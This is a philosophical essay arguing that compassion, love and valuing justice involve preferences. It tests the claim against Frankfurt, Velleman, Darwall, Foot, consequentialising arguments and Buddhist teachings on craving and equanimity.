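Martha Nussbaum's account of compassion implies that it requires preferences, although she analyses it as a set of judgements rather than wishes. *Upheavals of Thought* treats emotions as discriminating responses to what is of value. In compassion, one judges that something seriously bad has happened to someone, that the person didn't deserve it, and that the person matters to one's own goals, as someone whose good one should promote. A mind without preferences could presumably make the first two judgements about people who are starving. It couldn't make the third, because having a goal means at least preferring to reach it, so such a mind would have no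 goals for them to matter to. Without the third judgement, the analysis would count the torturer as compassionate, since he may know that his victim is suffering badly and doesn't deserve it.

Compassion involves preferences even in two kinds of case where it might seem not to. In the first, a hospice nurse sits with a dying man and has stopped hoping that he will recover. She isn't trying to change the outcome, and her compassion may be deeper for that, but she would still prefer him to be comfortable rather than in pain, and to have company rather than die alone. In the second, a reader feels compassion for people whose suffering is long over, such as the victims of a medieval plague. The reader can't wish for that suffering to end, but can wish that it had been lighter or had not happened, which is still a preference for one way things might have gone over another.

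Suppose the mind at the famine button notices the starvation, judges it terrible and feels pain whenever it thinks of it, but does not prefer that the famine end. We could call this distress or empathy, but not compassion. Compassion differs from the torturer's knowledge and the visitor's discomfort because it favours the person who suffers, so the preference premise is true of compassion.

### Love as concern

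Love is a harder test, since there is a serious philosophical argument that it involves no such wish. Harry Frankfurt disagrees. In *The Reasons of Love*, he describes love as a disinterested concern for the existence of the beloved and for what is good for it. The lover wants the beloved to flourish and come to no harm, and not merely as a means to something else, as an employer might want his staff to stay healthy so that they can work. Frankfurt thinks love has less to do with feelings or beliefs than with a "configuration of the will", a practical concern that shapes the lover's purposes and priorities.

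Much of what people associate with love is not essential to it on Frankfurt's account. A lover may not enjoy the beloved's company, and may even find the beloved distasteful. Love also need not be a response to any special merit. Frankfurt says that he loved his children before they were born, when he knew nothing about their characters, and that they are precious to him because he loves them, rather than the other way round.

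A lover must be ready to treat the beloved's interests as reasons. Frankfurt adapts the philosopher Bernard Williams's well-known example of a man who can save only one of two drowning people. If the man loves one of them but doesn't see her distress as a reason to save her rather than the stranger, Frankfurt concludes that he doesn't really love her. Quinn notes that Frankfurt considers disinterested concern conceptually necessary for love. If Frankfurt is right, love requires preference.

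Frankfurt distinguishes love from charity, which can be just as disinterested but is impersonal. Someone who wants to help the sick may not mind which sick people he helps, whereas a lover can't accept a substitute for the beloved. But the charitable person still prefers that the sick get help rather than none. So the objector doesn't have to say that the mind at the button must love the starving to care about them. Charity would be enough, since a charitable mind would also rank the famine's end above its continuing.

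Frankfurt argues in his lectures that if we cared about nothing, so that our response to the world was "utterly and uniformly flat", we would have no reason to care about anything. He thinks that what a person has reason to care about always depends on what he already cares about, so someone starting from complete neutrality could not begin to work out what to care about. If caring requires preferring, a mind without preferences could never reason its way into caring about the famine.

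### Velleman's argument that love has no aim

The main rival to Frankfurt's view comes from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Whiting (2025) contrasts Frankfurt with Murdoch, for whom love involves detached attention to another person's independent value. In *Love as a Moral Emotion*, the philosopher David Velleman (1999) developed Murdoch's idea into an argument that love is not directed at any result.

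Velleman begins by quoting nine philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Frankfurt, most of whom explain love through desires to benefit the beloved, to be with the beloved, or both. He thinks they have unwittingly kept the form of Freud's theory, and he calls their theories "aim-inhibited versions of Freud". For Freud, love is a drive to relieve an inner tension, and its object is a replaceable means to that relief. The philosophers replaced sex with kindness and companionship but still assumed that love must be a motive towards some aim.

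Velleman's first argument against them is that people can love without these desires. He says it is easy to love someone whose company you can't stand, such as a meddlesome aunt, a cranky grandfather or an overcompetitive sibling. Divorcing couples who tell their children that they still love each other but can't live together may be telling the truth. Velleman thinks love doesn't require a desire to benefit the loved one either. He promotes his own children's interests almost daily. He also loves his parents, brothers, friends and former teachers, and would do them a favour if they asked, but he has no continuing or recurring desire to do things for them. He thinks a lover who constantly felt the urge to help, share, please and impress would be unbearable to live with.

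Velleman then has to explain how an attitude can motivate someone without having an aim. He borrows Kant's idea that a person, and not only a result, can be the end of an action. Suppose you go to a religious service for the sake of your late mother, who would have wanted you to. You are fulfilling her wish, but people can fulfil a wish without acting for the sake of the person who has it. A stranger who once gave your mother his seat on the bus, for example, may have done so because he always defers to elderly ladies. You want to fulfil her wish for her sake, so she is an end that you value as she already is, or was, rather than something you are trying to bring about.

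Velleman describes love as an "arresting awareness" of a person's value. Kant thought that respect for a person checks our self-interest and stops us from merely using them. Velleman suggests that love instead suspends our emotional defences, so that we really see the other person and what happens to them can affect us. He thinks love feels more like wonder or awe than like an urge. We then respond to the person with sympathy, fascination or attraction, but also sometimes with hurt, anger and even hate. Love releases these responses but is separate from them. This explains why love often leads to kindness without including a permanent desire to be kind.

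Velleman also argues that love responds to a value that rules out comparison. Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while persons have a dignity, which has no equivalent. Velleman associates preference and choice with price. We can't bring about every outcome we might want, so we have to compare outcomes and choose. But when we appreciate a person's dignity, we respond to that person alone, without comparing them with anyone else. This is how a child can be special to her parents even though every other child is special too. Velleman agrees that the man in Williams's example should save his wife, but he thinks the reasons for preferring her come from their commitments and shared history, and perhaps from the man's attachment to her, rather than from love.

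Velleman's view of love comes close to supporting the speaker's position. If he is right, love is an attitude towards a person in which we value them without ranking them, and desires about how they fare are only some of its effects.

### Whether a lover can lack preferences

Velleman's examples show convincingly that we can love people without wanting their company, but Frankfurt can accept this, since he doesn't think that enjoying the beloved's company is essential to love. A man who avoids his meddlesome aunt can still prefer that she stay healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) makes a similar reply about the desire to benefit someone. That desire may be present but outweighed by desires to keep away from the relative, or it may be a disposition to watch for times when help is needed. *A Tripartite Theory of Love* (Shpall 2018) reports critics' complaint that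 Velleman's cases are under-described, and adds that parents of grown children remain devoted to them in many ways that aren't grasping.

A preference is much weaker than the urges Velleman describes. Most people prefer that their house not burn down, but they feel no recurring desire about it and may not think of it for months. Velleman isn't filled with an urge to do something for his friend, yet he would presumably be very sorry to hear that the friend had cancer. His examples show that someone can love a person without actively trying to help them, but none of them involves someone who loves a person and has no preference about whether that person lives or dies.

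Such a lover is hard to imagine. Suppose a woman says that she loves her brother and sees his value more clearly than anyone, but doesn't prefer his recovering from pneumonia to his dying of it. She isn't angry with him, and she doesn't think that death would be a release. We would suspect that she didn't understand her own feelings, or was using "love" to mean something like aesthetic appreciation. Shpall thinks that if someone is largely unmoved by how a thing fares, this is pretty conclusive evidence that they don't love it. He also points out that when we doubt that someone loves a person, we typically tell them what they would do if they really did.

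The argument about dignity doesn't help this sister either, because it concerns comparisons between persons. A father may refuse to rank his daughter against any other child and find the request obscene. He can still rank her recovery above her death, because those are two outcomes for the same child. If anything, the reason he won't trade her for another child is also a reason to want her to live.

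Love for the dead is a better case for Velleman's side. The encyclopedia cites Neera Badhwar's point that we can go on loving people who can no longer be harmed or benefited, which is puzzling if love is a desire for their good. It replies that the old desires turn into wishes once we understand we can't act on them. A widower has no plans for his wife's welfare, but he would still rather she had lived longer and suffered less at the end. Preferences can concern the past, so love without an aim can still involve preferences.

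Velleman concedes that love often leads to benevolence, because it exposes our sympathy to the other person's needs. He also says he could accept a version of the claim that whoever takes a person as an end must always want some outcome for that person's sake. He would still deny that taking the person as an end is nothing more than wanting the outcome. Someone could therefore hold Velleman's view of what love is and agree with the objector that nobody loves without preferring something.

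But if he claims only that love often or usually brings such desires, that isn't enough to establish the preference premise. Brogaard, in *Friendship Love and Romantic Love*, agrees with Velleman that love only tends to bring desires, and compares this to fear's tendency to make us fight or flee. A frightened person may freeze instead, and a lover might likewise lack the usual preferences.

But the comparison also suggests a limit to what can be missing. The person who freezes in front of a bear doesn't behave in the usual way, but would still much rather that the bear went away. In Velleman's exceptions, the desire to help is absent because nothing calls for help, as when the friend is well or the brother is busy with his own life. The famine button is different, because the need is extreme and the mind has no competing motive. For the speaker's purposes, "usually" would have to allow for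 exceptions in these conditions, and Velleman gives no example of one.

His account also gives a reason to doubt that a mind could love without having preferences. He says that love makes us vulnerable to the other person. A mind that responded in the same way whatever happened to the beloved would not be vulnerable to them in any ordinary sense. If it instead felt joy at their recovery and grief at their death, we could infer that it preferred their recovery.

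The speaker could drop vulnerability from the account and keep only the awareness of value. Brogaard lends this some support by observing that a person whose partner has cheated may put her defences back up and still love him. But awareness of value alone is hard to distinguish from judging that someone is valuable. The encyclopedia raises a version of this problem for Velleman, who needs to explain why love affects our feelings and motives so deeply when a judgement with the same content does not. *Loving a Narrator* (Lopez-Cantero 2024) revises his view so that in loving someone we evaluate her "inner narrator", the capacity to make her actions intelligible to herself. This may better explain why we love particular people, but it doesn't make awareness of value alone any more like love.

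Love for something that cannot fare well or badly may be an exception. One of Shpall's examples is a nun, modelled on Teresa of Ávila, who devotes her life to God. If nothing can harm or benefit God, she can't prefer that God fare well rather than badly, because there are no such alternatives to rank. She presumably still prefers praying to not praying, so she has some preferences, but her love doesn't consist in a preference about God's good. The argument might therefore not apply to a mind that loved only such things, but it would still apply to compassion for starving people, who can be harmed and helped.

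### Caring for someone's sake

Darwall's account of care explains what Velleman gets right and shows how the objector should restate his premise. Darwall says that when we care for a person, we desire her good both for its own sake and for her sake. The direct object of the desire is her doing well, and the indirect object is the person herself.

Someone can desire another person's welfare without caring about that person. John Stuart Mill thought that people come to desire money for its own sake because they associate it with the other things they want. Darwall suggests that someone might similarly come to desire another person's welfare through association, or on a whim. If she then fell ill, he would feel frustrated, as he might if his stamp collection were missing a stamp, but he wouldn't feel sad on her behalf. In the famine button case, he might rank the outcomes exactly as a compassionate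 person does without caring about the people who are starving.

So caring cannot simply be a preference, even one with the right content. Darwall adds that we say a man wants a woman to do well because he cares for her, never the reverse. This doesn't show that the preference is only an effect of caring, or that caring could exist without it. One thing can explain another and still be impossible without it. A triangle, for example, has three angles because it has three sides, but it couldn't have the sides without the angles.

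Darwall's own wording is slightly looser. He holds that whoever cares for someone ought to desire that person's good, and he compares this to the rule that whoever adopts an end ought to take the necessary means or else give up the end. People sometimes break that rule, as when a student sincerely intends to pass an exam but doesn't open a book for a week. Similarly, someone who cares for a friend may at times have no preference about him, perhaps because she is exhausted or depressed. But if a student never did anything towards passing, and never felt any pressure to, we would stop believing that he intended to pass. For the same reason, we would not believe that a mind cared for anyone if it had never preferred anything for anyone's sake, even though caring allows for occasional lapses.

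The preference premise is wrong if it means that caring is a preference, at least when the caring is for people. The weaker claim, that caring includes a preference, holds if we specify whose sake the preference is for. Lapses aside, caring for someone includes preferring, for her sake, that she fare well rather than badly. This version fits the hospice nurse, the widower and the man who avoids his aunt, and it still excludes the mind at the button.

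Concern for something's good applies only to things that can fare well or badly. Darwall suggests that if we can sensibly care about a species or a natural place for its own sake, then things can be good or bad for it even though it has no desires. Frankfurt goes further and counts social justice among the things a person can love. But it is much less clear what would be good for justice, or whether someone who cares about justice is trying to make things go well for it.

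## Justice and values that are not goals

Someone who cares about justice may want more justice in the world, or she may be set on acting justly herself. The two usually go together. A judge who wants fewer innocent people in prison will also refuse to convict the innocent man in front of her. But suppose convicting him would get five other innocent people released. She then has a reason to convict if she wants as little injustice as possible, but if she is set on acting justly, she will refuse, and she may not even count the five releases in favour of convicting.

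The preference premise is about preferring some states of the world to others, such as a world with less injustice to one with more. Many philosophers think that this preference isn't central to caring about justice. In their view, we should honour some values in our own conduct rather than promote them (bring about as much of them as possible). The speaker can use this idea to argue that she values justice without ranking states of the world.

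### Justice as a will and as a constraint

The Roman jurists defined justice as the constant and perpetual will to give each person his due. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described the sense of justice as an effective desire to act on principles of justice. In both definitions, the just person wills or desires to act in a certain way herself. A just debtor, for example, pays on the agreed day and needs no opinion about how much unpaid debt there is in the world.

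According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot thought of a virtue as a disposition of the will, and the will includes a person's innermost desires as well as her intentions. Someone who does the right thing when her heart isn't in it may therefore lack the virtue.

Justice also limits what people may do in pursuit of other goals. Foot illustrates this with two rescues. In one, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide when she hears of a man in danger somewhere else. She may drive on and leave him to die. In the other, the man is trapped on a narrow road, and she can reach the five only by driving over him. In both cases one person would die and five would live, but most people think she must not drive over him. Foot argues that the man has a right that others not interfere with him, and that this right is usually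 harder to override than a claim to help.

Such rights are a problem for the version of the preference premise that survived the discussion of compassion and love, which says that caring for someone includes preferring, for her sake, that she fare well. Respecting a person's rights may do her no good. Foot thinks it can be wrong to take away someone's possession even when the possession only harms its owner. A neighbour who leaves a drinker's whisky where it is because it belongs to the drinker isn't doing so for the sake of the drinker's health. If the neighbour has a preference, it must be about something else.

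### People before states of affairs

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that we value people, animals and things directly. We respect and love people, admire paintings and feel affection for pets. Piper (1996) reports in *Making Sense of Value* that Anderson thinks it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people and things involved in them. On this view, the end of a famine matters because the people who were starving matter.

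Anderson is probably right about the order of dependence, but a preference that depends on something else is still a preference. A mother who values her daughter's recovery only because she values her daughter still prefers that her daughter recover. Piper makes a similar point in setting out Anderson's view, saying that parents who were proud of their children's achievements but felt only indifference or regret when the children were in danger could not properly be said to value them at all.

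Honouring someone is a harder case for the objector. Anderson holds that we don't truly honour a person unless we do what counts socially as honouring her, such as applauding her or treating her with deference. Piper agrees, but thinks honouring is unusual in this respect. Like promising, it consists largely of public acts and doesn't depend on any particular emotion. A mayor can honour a fire chief by pinning a medal on him while thinking about something else. The act may involve no preference about the chief, but it is also poor evidence that the mayor values him.

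T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), criticises the idea that valuing a thing means promoting it. Hurka's *Value and Friendship* (2006) describes Scanlon's target as a "teleological" view on which only states of affairs have value, and the only response that value calls for is to bring such states about or keep them in existence. Scanlon finds this plausible for pleasure and pain but not for friendship. Someone who values friendship may well try to make new friends or encourage friendships between others, but she will mainly see reasons to be a good friend by being loyal, looking after her friends' interests and spending time with them. We would not admire her for valuing friendship if she betrayed one friend to make several new ones.

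Hurka replies that a teleological view can explain this. He thinks that friendship consists mostly of good attitudes towards things that are already good, such as a friend's happiness, and that these attitudes are worth less than the things themselves. He adds that a friend's happiness has more value from a person's own point of view than a stranger's does, because the two friends share a history. Suppose that, from Ann's point of view, her friend's happiness is worth 100 and a stranger's is worth 20. If an attitude is worth a quarter as much as its object, the fraction Hurka uses as an illustration, then one stranger's friendly concern for another's happiness is worth at most 5. Ann would have to produce more than twenty such attitudes to make up for sacrificing her friend's happiness. So on the teleological view, too, she should not betray her friend, except perhaps if she could produce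 a very large number of them.

Hurka does not claim to have vindicated the whole teleological view, and he allows that some of our reasons toward a friend, such as the reason not to lie to her, may come from constraints rather than from the value of any outcome. But the speaker would gain little even if Scanlon were entirely right. Scanlon denies that valuing friendship is mainly a matter of producing friendships, but he says it involves, among other things, concern for a friend's interests. Such concern normally includes preferring that the friend do well. People can also prefer things they don't promote, as when they hope for a sunny day. So someone can deny that all valuing is promoting, as Velleman does for love, and still accept that valuing involves preferring.

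### Foot's doubt about "the best state of affairs"

Foot's objection in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985) is more radical. Consequentialists rank whole states of affairs from best to worst and say that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Foot admitted that this view is compelling, because it seems that preferring the worse of two states of affairs must always be wrong. She responded by asking what "a better state of affairs" means.

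Talk of better and worse states of affairs has a clear use in connection with benevolence, which aims at the good of others. If rescuers can save either a small group or a large one, a benevolent person will think it better to save the large one. But justice is also a virtue, and it restricts what we may do out of benevolence. Foot thinks that once justice has forbidden an act, we can't go on to ask whether the act and its results together would make a better state of affairs than the alternative. In her view, what consequentialists call the best state of affairs is "simply a blank", and she points out that Aristotle's moral philosophy and Rawls's account of justice both managed without the idea.

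In an interview that Voorhoeve published in *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), Foot said that she couldn't get her feet on the ground with concepts like "the best state of affairs", whereas virtues and vices made sense to her. For example, when she asked a student why talkativeness should be a vice, the student had a direct answer: someone who is always talking has no time to think.

In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Samuel Scheffler (1985) doubts that the phrase loses its meaning whenever an act is unjust. Non-consequentialists often describe a dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would produce better results on the whole. If the consequentialist's question made no sense, it would be hard to explain why it troubles so many people who reject consequentialism. Scheffler also thinks that constraints remain puzzling without any talk of states of affairs,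 because it is unclear why doing an objectionable act once is wrong when that would reduce the number of times people do it.

Scheffler then argues that standard moral theories with constraints need a preference of some kind. If morality were indifferent to whether people broke its rules, it would be hard to see why anyone should follow them against his own interests. So there must be a moral point of view from which it is preferable that nobody breaks them. This argument isn't conclusive. A man who finds a wallet may return it simply because it belongs to someone else, a reason that concerns the owner, not the number of thefts in the world. Still, it would be strange if he cared this much about the owner but didn't mind whether somebody robbed her the next day.

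Foot's own virtuous person has preferences about how things go. Scheffler quotes a passage in which she says that a benevolent person must wish, in the abstract, for as little loss and harm as possible. This person doesn't wish for anyone, himself included, to kill in order to reduce the number of killings. Foot objects to combining everything into a single ranking of total states of affairs, but the objector needs only one strict preference, and the wish for less harm is one.

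### Redescribing acts as outcomes

The objector could instead argue that people who honour a value are in fact ranking states of the world. Philosophers call this kind of argument "consequentialising". In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) describes it as taking whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under a rival theory and treating it as relevant to how outcomes rank. An "outcome" here is everything that would be true if someone performed the act, including the act itself and who performed it.

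Suppose five other people will break their promises unless I break mine. An impartial ranking that counts every breach equally ranks the outcome in which I break my promise higher, since one breach is better than five. But most people think I should keep it. A ranking can give this result by treating a breach by me as ten times as bad as a breach by anyone else. Five breaches by others are then half as bad as one by me, so the outcome in which I keep my promise ranks higher.

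This ranking is specific to me. If everyone gives their own breaches a weight of 10 and other people's a weight of 1, different people will rank the same two outcomes differently.

| Whose ranking | Cost if I keep my promise | Cost if I break it | Higher-ranked outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 5 | 10 | I keep it |
| A bystander's | 5 | 1 | I break it |
| One of the five others' | 10 + 4 = 14 | 1 | I break it |

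The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a similar case with two other promise-breakers and explains the difference by each person's special responsibility for his own promises. Emet points out in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that such rankings give up the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism.

The weights need further adjustment to match what people believe about promises. My own breach counts for 10 and each of other people's counts for 1, so if breaking my promise would prevent eleven other breaches, the ranking favors breaking it. Someone who thinks I should keep it however many others break theirs could rank outcomes first by whether I break my promise, and count other people's breaches only to settle ties. The weights also favor breaking one promise today if I would otherwise break two next year, because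 one breach counts for 10 and two count for 20. To forbid this as well, a breach today would have to count for more than two next year.

With enough adjustments of this kind, a ranking of outcomes can match almost any moral theory. One possible exception is a theory that allows situations in which every available act is wrong. In an ordinary ranking of a few outcomes, at least one outcome has no other ranked above it, so the act that leads to it is permissible.

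### Why the redescription proves too little

The main reason to distrust this method as evidence about what people prefer is that it is so easy to apply. The same encyclopedia entry shows that it can also make a Kantian theory match a utilitarian one. Kantians think that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. Adding the assumption that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the most pleasure gives a Kantian theory that agrees with utilitarianism about every act. This agreement doesn't show that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham was secretly motivated by respect for humanity. Likewise, a ranking of outcomes can match everything a just person does without being a ranking she has.

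Some philosophers who use the method accept this. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own non-consequentialist theory to apply decision theory to cases where people are uncertain about the facts, and he calls his interest in doing so purely instrumental. He needs the ranking to give the right answers but doesn't need it to explain why they are right.

In *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, Hurley points out that "bring about" is ambiguous, which makes the redescription look more informative than it is. In a weak sense, every completed action, including keeping a promise, brings about a state of affairs, the one in which I have done it. In a stronger sense, I bring about a state of affairs only if that state is my reason for acting, as when I donate to famine relief to prevent a famine. My reason for keeping a promise is usually respect for the person I made it to. Weighting breaches, as in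 the example, treats promise-keeping like the donation, as if I were trying to achieve a low weighted total of breaches.

Critics also think the redescription reverses the order of explanation. W. D. Ross argued that if a broken promise is a bad thing, this is because breaking it is wrong. Christopher Howard imagines the Mafia threatening to kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He thinks you must refuse because of the value of the person you would be killing, whereas the redescription makes your refusal depend on a self-indulgent preference not to do the killing yourself.

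Defenders reply that the preference may come from the victim's value. You owe him respect, so you ought to prefer not to use him as a mere means, and the outcome in which you refuse therefore ranks higher for you. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) develops a view of this type by combining a consequentialist account of right action with a Kantian theory of value. This may well save the moral theory, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the speaker, because a just person could keep every promise without having the preference that defenders say she ought to have.

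A just person's preferences about outcomes may conflict with what she does. Suppose a father turns his daughter in to the police because he thinks he ought to. He may still wish he had failed to find her. So we can't infer which outcome someone prefers from the acts she thinks justice requires alone. The objector therefore shouldn't rest his case on consequentialising.

### Ranking acts

If just people needn't rank outcomes, the words "states of the world" in the preference premise are too narrow. The objector can easily revise the premise to say that caring involves preferring some things, which may be acts, to others. The judge who refuses to convict an innocent man ranks acquitting him above convicting him. Rawls's sense of justice is a desire to act on certain principles, and someone who has it would presumably rather act on them than not. The speaker claimed to rank nothing above anything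 else, so a ranking of acts would refute her just as a ranking of outcomes would.

She might answer that justice only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, and that sorting isn't ranking. A customs officer can sort parcels into legal and illegal ones without preferring the legal ones. This is a fair point about judging an act permissible. On van Benthem's definition, sorting things into good and not good already produces a ranking, but someone can make judgements that imply this ranking without having the preference. On the Roman definition, though, a just person must also be willing to do what is due, and the customs officer may sort every parcel correctly and still let the illegal ones through for a bribe.

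The speaker's stronger argument uses Foot's idea that an unjust act "cannot be done". A chess player who moves her bishop diagonally doesn't prefer diagonal moves to sideways ones, because sideways moves are not among the options she considers. Perhaps injustice is like this for a thoroughly just person. When she owes someone money, she thinks about whether to pay in cash or by cheque, and it never occurs to her to keep it.

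This describes many honest people well on most days. But chess players can cheat, and if our player notices that her opponent has left the room and that she could move a piece without anyone knowing, the illegal move becomes a real option. She may reject it at once, without weighing anything, but she has still considered two ways of acting and chosen one over the other. It is hard to say what more she would need to do to count as preferring to play fairly.

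### Following a rule without minding the result

Whether following a rule involves a preference depends on what "preference" means. If a preference is a settled disposition to choose, then anyone who reliably follows a rule has one, whatever their motive. The Roman jurists defined justice as a constant and perpetual will, which is such a disposition, so in this sense nobody could be just without preferences.

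If a preference is a mental ranking, someone can follow a rule without having a preference. Imagine a clerk who pays pensions on the first of every month because that is the date in the rulebook. He has no feelings about the pensioners, and if the date in the next edition were the fifth, he would pay on the fifth. He has never considered disobeying the rulebook. He gives each pensioner her due, and he may do so without ranking outcomes or acts.

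But there is little reason to think that the clerk values justice. Suppose he discovers that he accidentally left a widow off the list in March. If he cared about giving people what they were owed, he would be sorry and wish that he had paid her. If instead he feels nothing and simply looks up and follows the procedure for late payments, he is consistent, but he is guided by the rulebook rather than the widow's claim. He lacks the concern that virtue requires on Foot's account.

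The speaker could say that a just person feels guilt over her own wrongs without ranking anything. However, guilt about breaking a promise seems to include wishing that one had kept it. This wish is a preference about one's own past act, and it needn't extend to how many promises other people keep. Some just people might have preferences only of this narrow kind. *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case that could test for this. Someone reads a headline about a bystander who had to choose between killing one person and letting five die. Which outcome should the reader hope for before learning what the bystander did? A reader who hopes for neither may still be strict about never killing anyone herself. Her justice would then involve ranking her own acts but not these two outcomes.

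None of this helps the speaker much in the famine button case. No rule of justice forbids pressing the button, so even on Foot's view a benevolent mind can compare the two outcomes and prefer the one in which people eat. If the starving have a right to the mind's help, a just mind will also rank pressing the button above leaving it alone. If they have no such right, justice doesn't require the mind to do anything, and a mind that cared only about justice could lack a preference about the famine and still be just. But it would have no compassion for the starving, and the speaker says she cares about compassion too.

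## Sages said to have no preferences

Several traditions admire people who have given up preferences. Buddhists say that someone who has overcome craving feels compassion for every living being, and the Stoics said that their ideal wise person is indifferent to health and sickness but never fails in justice. If these people really rank nothing above anything else, the objector is wrong, and the speaker can cite them as examples of the kind of mind she claims to have. But a writer who praises having no preferences may only mean having no cravings or no tastes, so it matters what each tradition thinks the sage has lost.

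### Not picking and choosing

The best-known praise of having no preferences is the opening of the *Xinxin Ming*, a short poem from Chan, the Chinese school of Buddhism that became Zen in Japan. Richard Clarke's translation, which uses the older spelling *Hsin Hsin Ming*, begins, "The Great Way is not difficult for those who have no preferences." The poem's traditional author is Seng Ts'an, the Third Patriarch of Chan, but he probably didn't write it, according to Life Itself's *Faith in Mind* (2026), an edition of a translation by the Chan master Sheng-yen.

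"Preferences" is Clarke's interpretation. The Chinese phrase means picking and choosing, and Sheng-yen translates the condition as "If only you do not pick and choose." A Project Gutenberg version, "If only you dislike picking and choosing", is clumsy but keeps the Chinese verb for disliking.

Someone could stop picking and choosing, as the poem's first line asks, and still prefer some outcomes. Later lines go much further. They tell the reader to discard gain and loss, and right and wrong, "all at once". They also say that enlightenment has no likes or dislikes, and that when the subject disappears there is no measuring or comparing. Taken literally, this excludes moral preferences as well as craving, because a mind that had discarded right and wrong would not rank freeing an innocent man above jailing him.

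It is less clear whether such a mind has ties everywhere or gaps everywhere. The advice to contemplate all things as equal suggests ties, but gaps fit better with the absence of any comparing, since a mind that ranks everything as equal is still comparing. The poet also warns that sinking into a stupor is as bad as being bound by thoughts, so he doesn't seem to want the reader to lose the ability to tell things apart.

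The poem never mentions compassion. Chan monks get plenty of encouragement to be compassionate from elsewhere in their tradition, since Chan belongs to Mahāyāna Buddhism, whose followers vow to save all living beings. The poem may also describe how to meditate rather than how to do practical work such as running a hospital. Sheng-yen lectured on it only during seven-day retreats, as guidance for people in the middle of practice.

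Chan teachers noticed that recommending this state looks like preferring it. Several stories in the *Blue Cliff Record*, a twelfth-century collection, concern the poem's first line and the ninth-century master Zhaozhou. In Treetop Zen Center's *Blue Cliff Record, Case 2*, Zhaozhou says that he does not "abide within clarity", as if claiming the state would mean losing it. In another story, which Treetop Zen Center also reproduces, a monk asks him what not picking and choosing is. Zhaozhou answers with a line that legend gives to the newborn Buddha, about being the only honoured one in heaven and on earth. The monk objects that this is still picking and choosing. Zhaozhou calls him a stupid oaf and asks where the picking and choosing is, and the monk can't reply.

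The monk had a point. Anyone who works towards a mind without preferences prefers having such a mind to not having it, so the poem's readers still have at least one preference. This doesn't show that nobody could reach such a state, because that preference might disappear at the end.

### Thirst and the wish to help

In his first sermon, the Buddha named craving (*taṇhā* in Pali, literally "thirst") as the cause of suffering. *Are Freedom from Suffering and Boundless Compassion Contradictory Ideals* (Panaïoti, 2014) describes three forms of craving: longing for pleasures, clinging to what pleases us, and wanting what displeases us to disappear. Panaïoti traces all three to a delusion about the self. People treat their bodies, wealth, status and relationships as parts of "me" or as "mine", so they experience every change in them as a threat.

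Buddhists don't condemn every desire. The Pali word *chanda* means a wish to act, or zeal. It can have a bad object, such as sensual pleasure, but nobody could practise Buddhism without it. In an early dialogue, a brahmin complains to Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, that using desire to get rid of desire would take forever. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether this desire went away when he arrived. The brahmin agrees that it did. While it lasted, he preferred being in the park to not being there, but he could have had this preference without craving, which would have made him upset if he couldn't get in.

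The Buddhist term for compassion is *karuṇā*. Panaïoti thinks it probably comes from a verb meaning "to act", and he cites a commentator who defines it as "the desire to remove woe and suffering". Compassion requires this desire, so a mind with *karuṇā* that understood the famine button would prefer the famine to end.

Buddhists call compassion, goodwill, equanimity and sympathetic joy (being glad when others do well) the four immeasurables, because practitioners try to extend them to all beings. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century commentator, tells the meditator to begin with compassion for family and loved ones, then extend it to people he is indifferent to, and finally to his enemies. Someone who completes this exercise no longer favours his brother over a stranger, but he still ranks each person's relief above that person's suffering.

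Someone with equanimity can still have preferences, though this is harder to see. Suppose a woman drives her alcoholic brother to a clinic and he walks out the same evening. If she has equanimity, she isn't crushed, doesn't come to hate him and is willing to drive him again next week, but she would still rather he had stayed. Buddhaghosa warns that meditators may confuse equanimity with an ignorant kind of indifference that resembles it. Panaïoti's reading of the early texts supports the warning. The texts list three basic faults: attraction, aversion and *moha*, usually translated as "delusion". He thinks that in many passages *moha* means a drowsy apathy towards things that neither attract nor repel. If he is right, Buddhist training is supposed to cure this indifference, among other things.

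### Whether the compassionate suffer

Panaïoti's main question is how a perfected Buddhist can be free from suffering and also boundlessly compassionate. Compassion seems to involve distress at others' suffering, and according to Buddhist texts, the number of suffering beings is infinite. Someone who felt for all of them would apparently suffer without limit.

One solution is that a sage's compassion doesn't hurt. In an early text, a spirit named Sakka tells the Buddha that a man free from all ties shouldn't teach others. The Buddha replies that a wise person can't feel the compassion that comes from an attached mind, and that teaching out of concern for others doesn't bind him. Buddhaghosa likewise distinguishes compassion from sadness. But his exercise for developing compassion starts with ordinary feelings for loved ones, so Panaïoti finds it unclear whether the sage's compassion differs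 from ours in kind or only in how many beings it covers.

Later Sanskrit writers generally accepted that all compassion involves suffering, even the Buddha's, and Panaïoti builds his own solution on their work. In the fourth century, Asaṅga contrasted a parent's love, which consists in thirst, with a bodhisattva's love, which consists in compassion. A bodhisattva is a person far along the path to becoming a Buddha who works for the good of all beings. Panaïoti concludes that nirvana ends one way of suffering and leaves another. Ordinary suffering is about what happens to oneself. It comes from rigidly trying to protect the self against change, and it weakens people. A bodhisattva suffers only over what happens to others, because she is open to them, and the pain moves her to act. When she succeeds in helping someone towards nirvana, her pain gives way to joy.

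Under this solution, Buddhism no longer promises freedom from all suffering. Panaïoti accepts this and calls the result only mildly revisionary, because the self-centred suffering that does end is so common. He admits that the texts use the same word, *duḥkha*, for both kinds of suffering, and that parts of his reconstruction are speculative.

His account of the joy is less convincing than his account of the pain. If there are always infinitely many suffering beings, a bodhisattva always fails to help most of them, so her pain for them can't be merely a prelude to joy in their progress. He also says she meets such suffering "proudly", as an obstacle to overcome, which is an odd attitude for someone with no delusions about the self.

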